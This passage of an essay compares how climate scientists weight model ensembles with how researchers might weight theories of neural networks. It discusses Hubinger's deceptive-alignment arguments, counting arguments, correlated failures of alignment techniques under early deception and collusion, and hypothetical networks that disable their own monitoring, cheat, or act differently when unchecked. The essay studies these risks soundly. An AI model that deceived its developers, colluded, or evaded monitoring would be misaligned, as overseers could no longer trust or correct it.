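Levins replied that useful models are partly true and partly false, so sorting them into true and false ones misses the point. He divided each model into a core C, which all the models share, and a variable part V, which differs between them. If C implies the result R when combined with each of V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on, and these cover all the reasonable possibilities, then C alone implies R. Agreement therefore supports the claim "if C, then R", but not C itself, which needs its own evidence. Michael Weisberg, in *Robustness Analysis* (2006), went somewhat further and argued that such theorems are confirmed to some degree even without direct evidence for them. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* separates two questions that critics often confuse, namely how different the models must be to establish the theorem and how different they must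 be before anyone can apply it to the real world.

Climate scientists have to decide when agreement among their models is good evidence for a prediction. In 2011 Wendy Parker argued that it would be if at least one of the models were probably right about the matter, or if the models were much less likely to agree on a false prediction than on a true one. She did not think the ensembles of the time generally met either condition. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* describes her as concluding that the robustness of a result does not by itself justify significantly more confidence in it.

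The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argues that agreement among climate models counts as evidence. The models differ in many details, but in all of them greenhouse gases cause warming by trapping heat. Scientists have separate evidence for that cause and for many of the models' other assumptions, and the models reproduce many features of the observed climate. In Levins's terms, Lloyd has evidence for C as well as for "if C, then R". This answers Parker for a prediction such as continued global warming, which depends mostly on the shared physics. It helps much less with a prediction of rainfall in one region, which depends on the formulas for clouds.

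Hubinger's example is closer to the rainfall case. His two accounts differ on path dependence but share a core of assumptions, including that training is thorough enough for the network to fully understand what the developers want, that what they want is complicated, that the network pursues goals, and that the three kinds are the ones worth comparing. If his reasoning is sound and the core is true, deception is likely whether path dependence is high or low. Researchers who accept the core therefore don't need to settle the dispute about path dependence before they worry about deception. But because both accounts assume the core, their agreement adds no evidence for it.

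Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* starts from a different core, assuming that developers will first train a network to predict text and then to follow directions within ethical limits. Hubinger himself guesses that training on text alone won't produce deception, because predicting text is such a simple goal. A survey would find unanimous support for deception if it counted Hubinger's two accounts but left out Wheaton's.

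One commenter on *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models* pointed out that plausible accounts of a network often agree because training forces the network to do its task, whatever is going on inside, and so limits the possibilities. When the outcome is less constrained, as in forecasts of the distant future, plausible accounts can give very different answers, most of them false. Hubinger agreed. This matters for alignment because researchers worry most about behaviour that training has not constrained. Another commenter, a former biologist, reported that living systems and neural networks both turned out to be more orderly than people had expected, but often not in the ways anyone had guessed. If so, a set of guesses made in advance could all miss the same thing. A third thought that the most efficient way to predict some systems may be to run them.

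### The dispute over counting arguments

The simplicity argument in Hubinger's second account resembles a counting argument, which infers that training will probably produce a certain kind of network because there are more possible networks of that kind. He uses one himself as a first approximation, saying that there is roughly one way to have exactly the developers' goal and an enormous number of ways to have some other long-term goal. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that a network memorises its training examples and fails on everything else, because far more functions do that than fit the real pattern.

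They illustrate this with a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so an astronomical number of functions give the right answer to all 992 problems, and practically all of them fail on the rest. Yet networks trained this way learn to add numbers they have not seen. Networks can also represent the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data, and these were often close, in their weights, to ones that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely when there is no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities, and dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" makes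 any event 50% likely. They put the chance that deception of this kind arises spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

Hubinger and others replied that the parody counts the wrong things. Training selects settings of the weights, and many different settings can carry out the same simple function. Suppose a program has 1,000 bits. A general rule for addition takes up 100 and leaves 900 free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ versions of the program contain it. Memorising the examples takes 600 bits and leaves 400 free, which gives 2⁴⁰⁰ versions, including every possible way of answering the other problems. Versions with the rule therefore outnumber those that memorise by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰. Counting this way leads to the correct prediction that networks generalise. The argument's defenders say that it still favours deception, because specifying some arbitrary goal takes fewer bits than specifying the intended one.

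One commenter then asked what the counting still added if simplicity determined the weight of each possibility. The commenter also noted that in CoinRun, moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to make the AI system go for the coin, although an astronomical number of stranger rules would also have fitted those levels. Defenders of the argument answered that a system that plays CoinRun is far too simple to scheme, and that their argument applies to networks that can already plan and deceive. The discussion continues, and *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, returns to the same form of argument.

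The parody refutes a raw count of functions, but not a count weighted by simplicity. The weighted count is only as good as its assumptions about which functions are simple in training, and the toy case with 1,000 bits does not show that the same measure of simplicity applies to real networks. Belrose and Pope's other objection weakens Hubinger's claim of robustness more. Both of his accounts assume that almost any long-term goal would make a capable network behave well in training. This assumption explains why a small change to an early stand-in is enough when path dependence is high, and why deceptive networks can be so simple when it is low. It is most plausible if a network's goal is separate from its ability to pursue goals, so that one goal can replace another without affecting the rest of the network.

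Belrose and Pope doubt that networks work this way. They think a network learns many rules of thumb, which people may later describe as a goal. They argue that even an explicit search need not amount to scheming. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to end in a lawsuit. Searching through more plans would turn up some that the second network rates too favorably, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating, but not a plot to blackmail the administrators. If they are right that networks have no separable goal, both of Hubinger's accounts fail however path-dependent training is, and to that extent the two accounts are not independent.

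### How much correlation costs

Statisticians have a formula for this kind of dependence, at least when the answers are numbers. Suppose that N theories estimate the same quantity, each with errors of variance σ², and that ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The error of their average then has the variance

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

N independent theories would give σ²/N. The correlated theories are therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

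effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 30 theories and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 30/9.7, or about 3. Adding more theories hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. Four independent theories would have a higher effective number than a thousand theories with this correlation. If 25 climate models have typical errors of 1°C, a correlation of 0.3 raises the likely error of their mean from about 0.2°C to almost 0.6°C.

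Averaging any number of theories doesn't remove a bias they all share. If every climate model lacks a process that adds half a degree of warming, their average is half a degree too low. The spread doesn't reveal the bias either, since it shifts every answer by the same amount. Correlated errors have a similar effect. If each theory's error has variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance among the theories' answers is, on average, σ²(1 − ρ). A higher correlation therefore makes the theories agree more closely, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence. At a correlation of 0.9, the typical spread is only about a third of the typical error. Close agreement is therefore weak evidence until someone has examined what the theories share.

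Climate scientists can examine part of this directly, because their models inherit code. Kuma et al. (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which took part in CMIP's third, fifth or sixth phase. They concentrated on atmospheric physics because, as Stanley (2023) explains in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models*, scientists think this part of a model, especially its treatment of clouds, contributes most to the uncertainty about climate sensitivity. The 167 models fell into 12 main families, and models in the same family often had similar climate properties.

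The 114 models would count as 12 independent models if the members of each family were exact copies and the families were unrelated and equally large. But models in the same family can behave very differently, as CESM2 and NorESM2 do, and models from different families can share errors, for example because modellers tune them to the same observations.

Kuma et al. then reweighted the models so that large families no longer dominated the average. For example, if six models from one family had a climate sensitivity of 5°C, two from another had 3°C and two from a third had 2.5°C, the average over models would be 4.1°C, but the average over families would be 3.5°C. Reweighting the real ensembles partly reconciled the fifth and sixth phases, which had differed in climate sensitivity and in how clouds responded to warming. So some of the apparent change between the phases seems to have come from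 which families supplied more models.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Alignment researchers have begun to ask the same question about their safety techniques. Many now rely on defence in depth, using several imperfect protections in the hope that they won't all fail at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this depends on independence. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated.

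They compared seven techniques on seven conditions that might make a technique fail. One is that the technique is so expensive that developers may not use it. Others are very advanced or suddenly improving AI, deception that emerges early in training, collusion between AI systems, and tasks whose results are about as hard to judge as to produce. The last two are unsafe generalisation from alignment training and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general.

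| Technique | How it works | Conditions that might make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the network's answers | Advanced AI, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard-to-judge tasks, unsafe generalisation |
| AI feedback | Another AI system rates the answers by written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger network | The same five, and collusion |
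| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | Advanced AI, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard-to-judge tasks, unsafe generalisation; perhaps cost |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change activations linked to concepts such as honesty | Early deception, unsafe generalisation |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for AI systems, which then learn from the combined result | Cost, unsafe generalisation |
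| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions but does not act | Cost; perhaps advanced AI and collusion |

The three techniques that take the fewest resources to use today, the first three in the table, have almost the same weaknesses, so combining them adds less protection than combining three independent techniques would. Debate and representation engineering share only one condition under which they fail. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, and suggest that a less reliable technique can deserve priority over a better one if it fails in different circumstances.

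They base all this on their own reading of the literature, without experiments, and describe the analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain. Some entries in their table are doubtful even by their own account. They mark iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Two techniques with the same weakness also won't necessarily fail on the same occasion. To estimate how correlated the failures are, researchers would have to apply several techniques to the same networks and record which failures coincide.

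### What theories of networks share

Nobody appears to have made a genealogy of neural network theories. It would trace assumptions, evidence and people instead of code, and would show that some theories are more closely related than they look. One of Hubinger's reasons for believing in low path dependence is grokking, and the evidence for it comes from small networks that learn arithmetic. Researchers in learning dynamics, singular learning theory and mechanistic interpretability have all used tasks like this. Belrose and Pope's main illustration is also arithmetic, and people on both sides of the dispute over counting arguments appeal to CoinRun. If small networks with tidy tasks are a poor guide to large ones that write software, these theories could all be wrong in the same direction.

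Research on language has a similar bottleneck. The study that traced the circuit for indirect objects used GPT-2 small, a transformer (the type of network behind current chatbots) with only about 120 million weights, and many later studies have used the same network. Tools can also build in an assumption. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into simpler components, represent each component as a direction in activation space, so two studies that use them may both find linear features partly because of the tool. A fairly small number of companies and academic groups also do much of this work, and they read and build on one another's results. For deceptive alignment, the same person wrote both of the accounts that agree.

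Some theories have very little in common. The kernel limit comes from the mathematics of infinitely wide layers, and the persona account comes largely from observing how chatbots behave. Agreement between them on a question about safety would be impressive, but they rarely address the same question. The accounts that do, such as those about whether a network will deceive its developers, are mostly informal arguments with overlapping premises.

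When Levins saw that two of his models both ignored genetics, he built a third that included it. Researchers could do the same for deceptive alignment by adding an account in which the network has no separable goal, such as the bundle of heuristics. Belrose and Pope's version of that account leads to the opposite prediction, so the prediction of deception is not robust across current theories. It may still be robust among theories on which networks pursue long-term goals. If so, researchers would learn more from checking whether a given network has such a goal than from adding another argument that assumes one.

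## Weighting theories by performance and independence

Researchers can keep every theory in the ensemble and give less weight to those that predict badly or nearly duplicate others. Climate scientists have developed a formula for this and measured how much it helps.

### The case for unequal weights

Giving every model the same weight is a judgement about the models, and it rests on strong assumptions. *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* (Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues, 2017) lists four: the models are reasonably independent, they are equally plausible, they are spread around the truth, and their range matches the real uncertainty. Strictly speaking, none of these holds for the CMIP ensembles.

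In some climate models, the Arctic's September sea ice has almost disappeared already, while other models still have more ice in 2100 than the Arctic has now. A model with no ice left can't directly show when the real ice will disappear. Researchers also can't easily correct its projection by subtracting its present error, because the amount of melting depends on the absolute temperature. It is hard to justify giving such a model the same weight as one that reproduces today's ice.

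Knutti and colleagues follow Wendy Parker in looking for models that are adequate for predicting a particular quantity, rather than for the best model overall. A model can therefore have a high weight for sea ice and a low one for rainfall. Only a basic fault, such as creating energy or water from nothing, would count against a model for every purpose. Theories of neural networks would also need a separate weight for each kind of prediction. The kernel limit might deserve a high weight for predicting the loss of a very wide network and almost none for predicting whether a chatbot will deceive its developers.

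Weights also correct for unequal numbers of runs. Some centres submit a single run of their model and others submit dozens, so an unweighted average over all runs would favour the centres with the most computing time.

### The formula

The scheme uses two distances. D_i is the distance between model i and the observations, usually the root-mean-square difference on a chosen set of measurements. S_ij is the distance between models i and j, calculated in a similar way. A model that looks nothing like the Earth must get no weight, and adding an exact copy of a model must not change the result.

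The scheme scores performance with a bell-shaped curve. The term exp(−(D_i/σ_D)²) is 1 for a model that matches the observations perfectly, 0.37 for one at a distance of σ_D, and 0.02 at twice that distance. The constant σ_D therefore sets how much a poor fit lowers a model's weight.

For the second requirement, the scheme counts how many copies of model i the ensemble effectively contains. The model itself counts as 1. Every other model adds exp(−(S_ij/σ_S)²), which is 1 for an exact copy and close to 0 for a model much further away than σ_S. Dividing the first term by this count gives the weight:

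w_i = exp(−(D_i/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−(S_ij/σ_S)²))

Finally, the researcher rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose there are three theories of a network. A and B are duplicates with D = 0.5. C is very different from both and fits less well, with D = 1. The chance that the network will switch off its own monitoring is 10% according to A and B and 60% according to C.

| Scheme | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Combined estimate |
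|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Performance only, σ_D = 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 20% |
| Performance and independence, σ_D = 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 26% |
| Performance and independence, σ_D = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 12% |

In the third row, the numerator is exp(−0.25) = 0.78 for A and B, and exp(−1) = 0.37 for C. A and B are copies of each other, so each has a count of 2, which halves its 0.78 to 0.39. C has no copies and keeps its 0.37. C's independence almost makes up for its worse fit, so the combined estimate is close to the one from equal weights. Halving σ_D more than halves the combined estimate, although the theories and the evidence are the same.

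The choice of σ_D therefore needs a justification. A very large value removes performance differences from the weights, as in model democracy, and a very small one gives nearly all the weight to one or two models. Both extremes of σ_S, by contrast, make the weights depend on performance alone, because a tiny value treats every model as independent and a huge one treats every model as a copy of all the others.

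### Letting a model play the truth

Climate scientists can rarely choose σ_D by checking which value has given the best forecasts. Knutti and colleagues considered using data up to 1990 to predict 2020, but the early records are short and often poor, modellers have already used the later data to build and check their models, and there is only one observed outcome, in which natural fluctuations partly hide the trend.

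They used a perfect-model test instead. They removed one model from the ensemble and treated its simulated past as if it were the observations. They weighted the remaining models by how well each matched that past, then compared the weighted projection with the removed model's known future. They repeated this with each model in turn.

For Arctic sea ice, a small σ_D gave the best central estimates in this test, but it made the uncertainty ranges too narrow, so the model treated as the truth fell outside them too often. The smallest σ_D for which the 90% ranges contained the truth in about 90% of tests was 0.37. Near-copies in the ensemble may have made the test too easy. With only one model per institution, the value rose to 0.57, which would make the ranges about 20% wider. Using 0.37, Knutti and colleagues projected that the Arctic would be nearly free of ice in September by 2100 under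 a medium emissions scenario, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres. The unweighted ensemble's range was too wide to support a conclusion.

The best-known application to global warming came after the hot models appeared in CMIP's sixth phase. In *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*, Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) weighted 33 models, with 129 runs in total. They measured performance from 1980 to 2014 against the average of two reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that combine measurements with a forecasting model. Their five diagnostics were the temperature trend and the global pattern and year-to-year variability of both temperature and sea-level air pressure. They measured the distance between models using the average patterns of temperature and pressure.

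The trend was the most informative diagnostic because models that warmed faster in the recent past generally warm faster in the future. It was also the noisiest. Runs of the same model differed in their trends about as much as different models did, so a model could score well by luck. Brunner and colleagues therefore gave the trend half of the total and the other four diagnostics the rest, a mixture that did well in a first round of perfect-model tests. They also used the tests to set σ_D to 0.43. They set σ_S to 0.54 based on the distances between repeated runs of the same model, which are known copies.

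In a second round, the researchers treated each of 27 models from CMIP's fifth phase as the true climate, leaving out its direct relatives in the sixth phase. They scored the whole weighted distribution, penalising a range that was in the wrong place or had the wrong width. Weighting improved the median score by 12 to 22%, depending on the scenario and period, but in about 15% of cases it made the projection worse, by up to a quarter. The worst case for late-century warming under high emissions came when the Japanese model MIROC-ESM was treated as the truth. Based on MIROC-ESM's simulated past, the scheme favoured models with less warming, but MIROC-ESM then warmed more than the unweighted average.

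The average improvement may overstate the benefit for the real Earth. Many of the largest gains came when an unusual model served as the truth, and Brunner and colleagues expect the real climate to be closer to the middle of the ensemble, partly because modellers tune their models to it. The test also can't reveal an error that all the models share, since the model serving as the truth has the same error.

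With weights from the real observations, the projected warming fell:

| Quantity | Unweighted mean | Weighted mean | Weighted likely (66%) range | Change in width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2081–2100, high emissions | 4.1°C | 3.7°C | 3.1–4.6°C | −13% |
| Warming by 2081–2100, low emissions | 1.1°C | 1.0°C | 0.7–1.4°C | −24% |
| Warming when CO2 has doubled gradually | 2.0°C | 1.9°C | 1.6–2.2°C | −36% |

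The first two rows measure warming from the 1995–2014 average. Weighting lowered the upper end of the ranges but hardly changed the lower end, because the hot models lost most of their weight. Of the five models with the lowest weights, four warmed by more than 2.5°C by the time CO2 had doubled. The best performer, GFDL-ESM4, received about four times the weight it would have had under equal weighting, and the bottom three received less than a twentieth of theirs.

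Brunner and colleagues also tested the independence term by entering one run of a model as if it were a new model. When they did this with MIROC6, which does not closely resemble any other model, its weight fell by almost half and the other weights did not change, as intended. When they did it with the German model MPI-ESM1-2-HR, its weight fell by only about 20%, because it had already been reduced for the model's similarity to several others. Those similar models also lost some weight. Most of them share components with MPI-ESM1-2-HR, but one, MRI-ESM2-0, has no obvious connection to it.

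### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging instead treats the weights as probabilities. It starts with a probability for each model, raises or lowers it according to how well the model predicted the data, and averages the models' forecasts using the updated probabilities. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) applied the method to 37 models from the sixth phase to estimate how much the planet warms for every trillion tonnes of CO2 that people emit.

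For each model they fitted a straight line between total emissions and simulated temperature, and then checked how well the line matched the observed temperatures of 2016 to 2024. The weight of a model is proportional to

(σ_k²)^(−n/2)

where σ_k is the typical size of the model's errors and n is the number of years, which is 9. A model with errors 20% larger than another's therefore gets about a fifth of the other's weight. The highest weight went to the American model GISS-E2-1-G, with 0.11, and seven models had weights close to zero.

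The weighted estimate was 0.58°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a 90% range of 0.37 to 0.79. The IPCC's figure is 0.45°C, with a range of 0.27 to 0.63. When Jiang and colleagues combined each estimate with the same projections of future emissions, theirs gave 2.67°C of warming by 2100 and the IPCC's gave 2.39°C. They tested the method by fitting it to data ending in each year from 2018 to 2021 and predicting temperatures up to 2024. The predictions matched the observed temperatures well, but these tests cover at most six years, while the projection covers more than 70.

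Jiang and colleagues weighted models from the same phase of CMIP as Brunner and colleagues, also by how well the models matched observations, but they report higher projections than the unweighted ensemble's, whereas Brunner and colleagues' were lower. The two groups used different diagnostics and periods, and Jiang and colleagues have no term for independence. They treat several runs of one model as a single entry, but they count CESM2 and CESM2-WACCM separately, although these differ only in their atmosphere. Their nine-year period is probably a bigger weakness than the missing term. If a trend over 35 years is noisy enough to vary widely between runs of the same model, nine years of temperatures can easily favour a model by chance. Brunner and colleagues' result therefore seems more reliable, and it also agrees better with the IPCC's independent evidence against the hot models.

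### When no candidate is true

Bayesian averaging also has a problem in principle, because it assumes that one of the candidates is true and that the data will eventually reveal which. If all of them are false, it still gives nearly all the weight to the least wrong one as data accumulate. In Jiang and colleagues' formula, a model with errors 20% larger than its rival's would get about 1/600 of the rival's weight after 35 years, even if both models were badly wrong.

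Suppose a network cheats on half of the tasks in some category. One theory predicts that it will cheat on 30% of them, and another predicts 80%. If it cheats on 50 of the first 100 tasks, the data favour the first theory by a factor of about 800,000. Bayesian averaging therefore predicts 30% with great confidence, although the network cheated half the time.

Stacking avoids this by choosing the weights that make the combined forecast as accurate as possible on cases not used to fit the theories. Here it would give the first theory a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, because 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50%. Neither theory has to be true, because the weights are not probabilities that a theory is true. Duplicates don't distort the result either, since adding a copy of a theory doesn't change which combined forecasts are possible. But stacking can't match a true value outside the range of the theories'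 predictions. If the theories predicted 20% and 30%, it would give all the weight to the second and still be wrong.

Stacking needs many observed outcomes of the kind it has to forecast. AI researchers can collect these for common behaviour that they can observe safely, and stacking is probably better than Bayesian averaging for forecasting such behaviour. It helps much less with behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

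### How weights can do harm

Andreas Weigel and colleagues warned in 2010 that weighting could make climate projections worse. Unequal weights let an average rely more on the better models, but less of the models' error cancels out. If the weights are wrong, the loss can be greater than the possible gain.

Suppose two models have independent errors, typically 1°C for one and 1.4°C for the other. Their simple average has a typical error of 0.87°C. The best possible weights, two thirds for the better model and one third for the other, reduce this only to 0.82°C. Someone who mistakes the worse model for the better one and reverses the weights gets an error of 1.00°C. That mistake increases the simple average's error by 0.13°C, more than twice the 0.05°C reduction from the best weights.

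In *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, Weigel accepts that performance weights can improve a forecast when there is enough data to estimate them. Seasonal forecasters can get enough by running their models on many past seasons. There is much less data for weighting projections of long-term climate change, and *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (2010) describes two further difficulties. Scientists hardly agree on which measurements separate good models from bad ones, and they may be using the same data to build, evaluate and weight the models.

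Knutti and colleagues replied that weighting models by irrelevant diagnostics amounts to weighting them at random, which hardly changes the average of a large ensemble. They thought scientists should worry just as much about leaving known errors and duplicates in place. Their first point is reasonable for 33 climate models, but not for a handful of theories of neural networks, where one undeserved weight can decide the result.

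Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, quotes the finding of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report that "no universal, robust method" exists for weighting an ensemble of forecasts from many models. Manski, an economist, would rather give up weighting and base decisions on the models' whole range. But the finding doesn't rule out a method that works for one particular quantity, which is all that Knutti and colleagues claim. They advise scientists to use equal weights when nobody knows which diagnostics matter, and always to publish the unweighted result next to the weighted one. The remaining disagreement is about how often scientists know enough to choose the diagnostics. Climate scientists have good physical reasons to expect that a model's accuracy on past sea ice is relevant to its projections of future sea ice, but no one has an equally good reason to think that a theory's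 success with grokking is relevant to its predictions about deception.

### Weighting theories of consciousness

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has already built a system that weights rival theories of consciousness, or subjective experience, to assess whether AI systems have it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 "stances", some of them scientific theories and others more informal views. Global workspace theory, for example, links consciousness to a central store that makes selected information available to many specialised processes. According to the biological analogy, a system is more likely to be conscious the more it resembles living organisms.

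Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of 206 indicators, such as an internal representation of itself. The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, such as intelligence and self-modelling, which are in turn evidence for or against consciousness. The strength of that second kind of evidence depends on the stance. Under a stance where a feature is eight times as common in conscious systems as in others, finding it raises the probability of consciousness a lot. If the feature is equally common in both, finding it makes no difference. Every system starts with a one in six probability of being conscious. The researchers update this probability separately under each of the 13 stances, then combine the results.

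They did this with equal weights and with weights from a survey in which 13 experts on consciousness rated how plausible each stance was. The experts' ratings gave the biological analogy about three times the weight of the view that consciousness depends on electromagnetic fields. Large language models of 2024 scored 0.08 with either set of weights. Chickens scored 0.47 with equal weights and 0.49 with the experts' weights. Humans scored 0.85 both times, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 0.006.

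The weights still matter despite this agreement. The experts disagreed so much that their average ratings were fairly even, which made the result close to that of equal weighting. The separate stances put the language models anywhere from 0.02, on the biological analogy, to 0.57, on the view that consciousness depends on cognitive complexity. Rethink Priorities' announcement, *First-ever systematic, probabilistic benchmark of AI consciousness*, therefore warns that large changes in the weights would change the results significantly. The framework in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) leads to the same conclusion, though it weights levels of description, from outward behaviour down to fine biological detail, instead of theories. Shifting most of the weight from the coarse levels to the fine ones made no difference to the verdicts on a human and a thermostat, for which the evidence is the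 same at every level. The weights mattered most for contested cases, including current AI systems.

The Digital Consciousness Model has neither the D nor the S of the climate formula. Its weights come from expert opinion because nobody can directly observe whether a system is conscious to check which stance was right. Humans come closest to a test case, and the stances' scores for them range from 0.60 to 0.96. But Shiller and colleagues attribute the low scores mostly to a lack of good indicators for those stances, so even this test does not clearly measure the stances themselves. The scheme also makes no allowance for overlap, and counts two versions of recurrent processing theory, which links consciousness to feedback loops, as separate stances.

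The 8% figure depends heavily on the starting probability of one in six, and Shiller and colleagues do not endorse it. They put more trust in their ranking of the four systems and in the direction of the evidence, which lowered the odds that the language models were conscious by a little more than half. *The Economist* used a version with newer data in August 2026.

### Distances for theories of neural networks

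Theories of networks should be easier to score than theories of consciousness, because researchers can observe what a network does. To calculate D, researchers would need a set of experiments and each theory's predictions, recorded before the results came in. The predictions would need a common form, such as the probability of each possible outcome. D could then be the root-mean-square gap between the predicted probabilities and what happened. A theory that assigned 90% to every outcome that occurred would have D = 0.1. One that assigned 50% to each answer on every yes-or-no question would have D = 0.5, so a theory would have to score below 0.5 to be useful.

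Many theories would make no predictions about many of the experiments. If the organisers entered 50% wherever a theory made no prediction, they would penalise narrow theories that are excellent within their scope. If they scored each theory only on the predictions it made, its supporters could avoid the difficult questions. It is probably best to calculate separate weights for each type of question, as Knutti and colleagues recommend for climate, and to leave out theories that do not address that type.

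S is harder to define. Climate scientists measure how similar the models' outputs are, which can penalise two independent models for both being right. Knutti and colleagues acknowledged this problem but did not think it was serious for their data, because the models were much further from the observations than duplicates were from each other. Good theories of a small, well-understood network might all be close to the observations and so look like copies. Researchers could avoid this by comparing the theories' mistakes, since two theories that are often wrong in the same way probably share an assumption.

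Even this could miss the assumption that matters. Hubinger's two accounts of deceptive alignment would seem far apart in experiments on path dependence, so both would keep their full weight, although their predictions of deception rest on shared premises. To calculate S for questions about deception, someone would also have to compare the premises behind each prediction and judge how much each premise matters.

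The two constants also raise practical problems. Brunner and colleagues could set σ_S because they had repeated runs of the same model. The equivalent for theories would be several researchers independently deriving predictions from one theory. The distance between their predictions would show how far apart two copies of the same theory can look, and how much of a theory's score depends on who applies it.

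To set σ_D, researchers could treat each theory as the truth in turn. For example, they would take the persona account's predictions about everyday behaviour as results, weight the other theories by how closely they matched, and check whether the weighted forecast came near the persona account's prediction for unsupervised behaviour. But this test needs many theories. With only six, the share of successes changes in steps of about 17 percentage points, so the test could not distinguish ranges that contain the truth 80% of the time from ranges that contain it 90% of the time.

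For rare and dangerous behaviour, the weights would therefore still depend largely on judgement, as they do in the Digital Consciousness Model. Researchers who publish a weighted estimate of such behaviour should at least report the equal-weight estimate and the estimate from each theory alongside it.

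## Keeping the whole range of theories without averaging

If the weights for rare and dangerous behaviour come mostly from judgement, a combined estimate can look more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. Manski would give up weighting. He asks scientists who can't rank their theories to report every answer the theories allow, and decision-makers to look for an action with tolerable results whichever theory is right.

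He wants to replace what he calls "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. His example is the American debate about climate policy. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report by five contrarian scientists, who warned that very aggressive emission cuts could do more harm than good. In September the National Academies answered that the evidence of harm from emissions was stronger than ever, but did not discuss what cutting them would cost. Someone who reads both reports still can't tell how much uncertainty the evidence leaves. Hubinger and his critics likewise reach opposite conclusions about deceptive alignment, largely because they make different assumptions about a network's goals.

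In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski writes that he knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, though scientists often settle such a dispute by choosing the simplest theory that fits the data. He also thinks averaging gets too much credit. If accuracy means squared error, the average of several forecasts always does at least as well as the forecasts do on average, however bad they are. Suppose two theories predict 0 and 4, and the truth is 10. Their squared errors are 100 and 36, which average 68. The squared error of their mean is 64, which is lower even though both theories are far off.

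### Partial identification

Manski's alternative comes from econometrics, where researchers ask what the data and some credible assumptions imply together. If only one value remains possible, they call the quantity point-identified. If several values remain, but fewer than logic alone would allow, it is partially identified, and the remaining values form the identification region. For a set T of theories that the evidence has not ruled out, where theory t gives the answer q(t), the region is

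Q = {q(t) : t in T}

The researcher reports Q, or its lowest and highest values.

Missing data provide the simplest case. Suppose a developer checks 90% of a network's actions and finds that 2% of those break a rule. If none of the unchecked actions break it, the overall rate is 1.8%. If all of them do, it is 11.8%. Collecting ten times as many actions would not narrow this range if a tenth of them were still unchecked. The developer can get a single figure of 2% by assuming that the network behaves the same way when nobody checks, but in alignment that assumption is itself in doubt. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions but make them less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

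Researchers can make assumptions that narrow the range of possible answers without giving an exact one. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes earlier work by Manski and Pepper on whether the death penalty affects murder rates. Answering that question requires estimating what the murder rate would have been under a different law. Researchers could assume that it would have stayed the same over time, matched the rate of a comparison group, or changed by as much as the comparison group's did. Each assumption gives an exact answer, and the three answers usually conflict. Manski and Pepper instead assumed that the quantities being equated differ by at most δ, which the researcher chooses. In the network example, a developer might assume that the rate among unchecked actions is at most 5 percentage points higher than among checked ones.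 The overall rate then lies between 1.8% and 2.5%, and anyone who distrusts the 5 can substitute another number.

How to combine ranges depends on what people believe about the assumptions behind them. Suppose three doctors estimate from their records that the survival rate under some treatment is 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If their patients all respond alike, all three ranges hold and the rate must be between 50 and 60%. But if the ranges came from three rival theories, only one of which is right, the rate could be anywhere from 20 to 100%.

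Even the full range may be too narrow. David Stainforth and colleagues argued in 2007 that the range of a climate ensemble is a lower bound on the uncertainty, since untried models could lie outside it. Römer, Huang and Römer (2025), in *Using CMIP6 temperature emulators for optimal climate policy under model uncertainty*, used 31 CMIP6 models and accept that no one can prove or disprove that these cover the true range of outcomes. Dominitz and Manski give an example from economics, in which Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent tried to explain American monetary policy in the 1970s by treating the Federal Reserve as if it had averaged three models of the economy since 1960. Economists had not yet developed two of the three when the period began, so a list of the theories available in 1959 would have omitted both. Cogley and Sargent therefore had to give each of those two a starting probability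 of 1%.

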